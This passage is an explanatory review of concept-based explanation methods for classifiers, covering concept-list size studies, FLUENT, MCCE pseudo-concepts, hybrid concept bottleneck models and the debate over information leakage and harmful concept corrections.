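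Language models can easily produce long lists of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that automatic lists work only if people can put the concepts into words and a pretrained model knows the field well enough to recognise them. Specialised tasks may meet neither condition. Classifiers built on such lists also tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as a sign that the lists omit useful information. That is plausible, but poor concept scores may also contribute. A list could include *tail* and still lose information if the score for *tail* mostly follows the class.

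A third source of concepts is the data. A program can cut images into segments and treat each group of similar segments as a concept, so nobody has to think of the concept beforehand. But a person still has to work out what the resulting set of pictures or direction in embedding space represents. If every picture in a group shows snow on a mountain, the person may label the group "mountain" and repeat the original mistake.

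An unnamed direction can still be useful in a search. In the earlier invented example, *mountain* has a cosine of 0.6 to the snow direction and needs a weight of 0.83 to correct the prediction. A discovered direction with a cosine of 0.9 and the same scale would need only 0.56, so the search would choose it over *mountain*. The explanation would then contain the label "group 17" and the group's pictures. This is less convenient than a word, but the reader at least knows that a name is missing.

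### How many concepts a person can use

Longer explanations are harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this with 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs. Three groups received lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively and marked which ones were in each photograph. The study software added up the marked concepts' weights to give a score for each of four scene classes, and the participants chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

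| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Model's answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column counts the class that scored highest on the concepts a participant marked. Guessing would give 25%. Participants shown more concepts took longer and overlooked more, and the model's answer was no easier to identify. Concepts also had little advantage over example pictures, although the task favoured them, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concept labels led to the model's answer.

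Participants then saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model, and chose the length they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues base their recommended limit of 32 concepts on these results, though they note that developers looking for faults may accept longer explanations.

This limit applies only to the concepts a person has to read, so a method can search a bank of 1,000 concepts and display three. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a short selection can be enough. For 166 of 200 bird species, it found a small set of concepts, averaging 8.4 of the 112 available, that preserved the model's performance on validation images. Given the true values of only those concepts, the model distinguished each species from all the others with an average balanced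 accuracy of 97%.

Their method also fills in concept values that are unknown or unreliable, using learned relations such as "this concept implies that one". It can estimate whether a bird has a striped wing if *striped wing* is already one of its concepts, but it cannot add new concepts.

### Using words the reader knows

A concept can also be in the bank and still mean nothing to the reader. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) proposes FLUENT, a method that uses experts' terms and shows the reader what those terms look like. Experts write rules for each class. One rule for a green metallic sweat bee requires a green head and thorax and pollen on the hind legs, and rules out a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. FLUENT chooses the rule that best fits the predicted class and concepts, taking into account how often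 each predictor makes mistakes. For this rule, it highlights the green parts and the pollen in the photograph, and illustrates the absent features with pictures of other bees.

Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. On artificial images, one classifier was right 39% of the time, while the classes implied by FLUENT's rules were right 85% of the time. Rules that are so much more accurate than the classifier cannot describe how it decides. On bee photographs, the rules were 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the classifier for all 12 networks tested.

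FLUENT also assumes that the experts' rules cover every image. It divides each rule's score by the sum of all the scores, so the confidences add up to 100% even if no rule fits. If two rules scored 0.0020 and 0.0001, the better one would get a confidence of 95%, although both fit badly. FLUENT would therefore give a bee that no rule covers the nearest available rule, much as a search of a concept bank returns a proxy when the true concept is missing. Mirhaji and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

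### Correcting for concepts nobody labelled

If nobody can supply the missing concept, researchers can still try to keep it from distorting the results for the other concepts. Gao and Chen designed MCCE (Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer) to do this for regression-based explanations. It assumes that the model's output is a linear function of the complete set of concepts, and that the embedding contains the information about all of them, including the unlabelled ones.

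MCCE starts with a matrix C, which has a row for each text and a column for each labelled concept value, and a matrix H, which holds numbers computed from the texts' embeddings. It removes from H everything that a linear regression on the labelled concepts can predict:

pseudo-concepts = (I − P)H, where P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

PH is the part of H that the labelled concepts predict, and subtracting it from H gives (I − P)H. The columns that remain, called pseudo-concepts, are orthogonal to all the labelled columns. MCCE then fits a regression that predicts the model's output from both the labelled concepts and the pseudo-concepts.

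MCCE's formula does not remove omitted-variable bias from the coefficients, although Gao and Chen present the method as a remedy for it. In ordinary least squares, adding columns at right angles to the existing ones leaves the existing coefficients unchanged. In the earlier regression example, *mountain* had no effect but received a coefficient of 1 because it often occurred with unlabelled snow. With MCCE's pseudo-concepts, the coefficient would still be 1, because they can account only for the part of snow that *mountain* does not predict.

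MCCE can improve the estimated effect for a single text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts a restaurant's star rating from a review. Reviews that praise both the food and the service get 4 on average, and bad service lowers the rating by 1. One review praises both but complains about noise, which nobody has labelled, so the model gives it 3. To estimate the effect of changing the service to bad, Gao and Chen's baseline method subtracts the model's actual rating from the rating that a regression predicts after the change. The regression doesn't account for the noise, so it predicts 4 − 1 = 3, and the estimated effect is 3 − 3 = 0, as if service did not matter. MCCE's pseudo-concepts can capture the fact that this review scores 1 below others with the same labels. The prediction after the change is then 2, and the estimated effect is 2 − 3 = −1, which is correct.

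Gao and Chen tested this on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews labelled for food, service, noise and ambiance. People had edited 2,299 original reviews to change one aspect at a time, giving 15,089 texts in total. The real effect of a change is therefore the difference between the model's outputs for two versions of a review. Gao and Chen hid one or two of the four aspects and compared the estimated effects with the real ones. The table gives the average errors with two aspects hidden. Cosine error measures only whether the estimated change has the right direction.

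| Model explained | Distance error: baseline | Distance error: CPM | Distance error: MCCE | Cosine error: baseline | Cosine error: CPM | Cosine error: MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

MCCE clearly beats the baseline, which uses only the labelled concepts. It is about level with CPM, an earlier method, on distance and slightly better on direction. CPM has to learn from pairs of original and edited texts, which are rarely available, while MCCE needs only ordinary texts. The comparison does not include a case with all four aspects labelled, so some of MCCE's advantage may come from details of the reviews unrelated to the hidden aspects. The evidence is also limited to one dataset with few concepts.

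The pseudo-concepts cannot be used to identify what is missing, because no single column has a fixed meaning. Mixing the columns in any reversible way gives new pseudo-concepts that fit the output equally well. The user must also choose how many pseudo-concepts to include. When three aspects were labelled and coded as nine columns, nine or twelve pseudo-concepts worked best.

### Adding an unnamed part to the model

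Instead of adding unnamed variables to the explanation, developers can build them into the model itself. An ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts the class from the named concepts alone. A hybrid model gives the final layer extra inputs, which come from the image and have no names. If that layer is linear, the score for a class is

(sum of weights × named concepts) + (sum of weights × unnamed inputs) + a constant

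Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou proposed a version of this for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which convert a trained network's embeddings into concept scores.

The unnamed part of a hybrid model mainly keeps accuracy high. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to recognise 200 bird species from photographs with only 22 named concepts. A model limited to those concepts was right 47.6% of the time. A hybrid that also had 500 unnamed inputs was right 73.3% of the time, and it predicted the named concepts almost equally well (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939).

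Whether the unnamed part also keeps the named concepts from becoming proxies depends on how the weights are trained. Suppose *mountain* is the only named concept and one unnamed input detects snow perfectly. If training fits both weights together, *mountain* gets its correct weight of 0 and the snow input gets 2. If training fits the named concept first and then fits the unnamed input to the remaining error, *mountain* keeps its misleading weight of 1.

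Fitting everything together has the opposite risk. The unnamed inputs may duplicate a named concept, and training can then divide the weight between the two copies in many ways, so correcting the named copy may hardly change the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that corrections work poorly in hybrid models with many unnamed inputs unless training encourages the final layer to use the named concepts.

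The unnamed part leaves a large gap in the explanation. In the bird experiment, nobody can tell from the names what raised the accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3%. It could have been the shape of the bill, which a biologist would accept, or the colour of the water behind the bird. In the dog classifier, the unnamed part could learn to detect snow and so preserve the fault that the developer wants to find. If the unnamed part contributes a lot, the list is incomplete, and the developer can look for the missing concept in the pictures where it contributes most.

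### Letting the named concepts carry the missing information

Information about a missing concept can also enter a bottleneck model through the named concepts, without any extra inputs. Suppose two bird species both have striped wings but differ in *bill colour*, which is not on the concept list. If the model outputs concepts as probabilities, training can push the score for *striped wing* to 0.97 for one species and 0.83 for the other. Both scores mean "present", so the concept looks accurate, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart.

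This is called leakage, and it makes *striped wing* a proxy for bill colour. Training creates the overlap between the two because it improves the predictions, whereas CCE searches a finished network and finds vectors that already overlap.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model may learn to store signs of spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change this hidden information, and the new recommendation might make no medical sense.

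They measure leakage by comparing a concept's predicted score with its true value. For concept i, their main measure is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the true value and y the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. If the true value of *striped wing* removes 20% of the uncertainty about the species and its predicted score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3. A second measure compares how much information the concepts carry about each other.

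Leakage may not show up in accuracy figures at all. Using artificial data, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that predicted the concepts with 99.3% and 99.5% accuracy and the class with 99.0% and 99.1% accuracy. They then replaced the predicted concepts with their true values. The first model did as well as a final layer trained on true values, but the second fell 30 percentage points short because its final layer had come to depend on details of the scores that the true values do not contain. Across eight datasets, the correlation between their main leakage measure and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

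Those two models differed in how they represented concepts, not in how many concepts they lacked. Parisini and colleagues also name incomplete concept sets as one of four main causes of leakage, along with weak training on the concepts, scores that can hold too much information, and an unsuitable final layer. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, reducing the number of bird concepts lowered accuracy more in models trained to limit leakage than in models that allow it. A leaky model can therefore remain accurate with a poor list of concepts, so people can't tell from its accuracy that the list is poor.

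Leakage is easy to prevent, but preventing it lowers accuracy. If the final layer receives only yes-or-no values and is trained separately from the concept predictors, the scores cannot carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in such models.

### Is leakage always harmful?

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect because, they argue, it makes corrections unpredictable, hides part of the model's reasoning and helps the model use spurious correlations. In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that some leakage is necessary, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and people will not use a model that is much less accurate. He also counts a hybrid model's unnamed inputs as leakage.

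He calls leakage benign if the extra part preserves the class information that the named concepts lack, and if the information that belongs to a named concept stays in the component that changes when someone corrects that concept. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a training penalty for wrong predictions made after all the named concepts have been set to their true values. With the penalty, hybrid models that had barely responded to corrections became more accurate as he corrected more concepts.

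The penalty also made the hybrid weight the named concepts much as the model without leakage does. On average across species, 4.31 of the hybrid's five largest weights were also among the five largest in the model without leakage. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.01 with the model without leakage.

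This is good evidence that the named concepts keep their roles, but it doesn't show much about how much of the decision they explain, because many small contributions can add up to more than a few large ones. If five named concepts each add 1 to a score and 500 unnamed inputs each add 0.02, the named concepts contribute 5 in total and the unnamed inputs 10.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't explain more with the same incomplete list of concepts. This is right about the task, since neither model can name a concept missing from the list. The argument is less convincing about the model's own decisions, because if a model uses only yes-or-no concept values, a reader can trace each answer back to those values, even when the answer is wrong.

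He accepts the concern about spurious correlations as legitimate, on the grounds that it applies to neural networks generally. For a developer looking for faults, it is probably the most serious objection. If the bank lacks the concept *snow*, leakage lets the model keep relying on snow while the explanation lists only acceptable concepts.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) later proved that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. A model can meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, and correcting a concept can still increase the error by any amount. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, so it refines his position more than it rejects it.

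This happens because the final layer can learn to compensate for wrong concept predictions. Suppose a model often misses red wings in shaded photographs, and its unnamed part detects shade. The final layer may learn that "no red wing" together with shade usually means a red-winged species. If a person then corrects the concept to "red wing", the final layer receives a combination that was rare in training, and its prediction may get worse.

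The training penalty applies only when someone has corrected every concept. In practice, a person might check only five out of fifty. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. If the error goes from 0.50 to 0.40 and then to 0.45, the second correction adds a penalty of 0.05. This second penalty can change the unnamed part and the final layer but not the concept predictions, so training cannot reduce it by making those predictions less accurate.

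They tested this on the bird photographs with 80 sets of 50 concepts, chosen from 312. For each set they trained hybrid models and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average error ever rose above its level before the first correction.

| Measure | First penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful correction orders | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Average of the largest increase in error | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
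| Species identified correctly | 78.2% | 78.1% |

The 91.2% figure counts even tiny increases, and the typical largest increase was small. But these are averages over many photographs, so a correction could increase the error much more on a single photograph. Without either penalty, correcting all the concepts increased the error by 0.0198 on average. Corrections were also more often harmful when the concept set left more of the task unexplained, so they are least dependable where the bank has the largest gaps.

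These experiments had no human participants and simulated each correction by inserting the true label from the dataset. Real users would make mistakes. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people given a list of 32 everyday concepts missed 43% of those in the picture, and many bird concepts are harder to judge.
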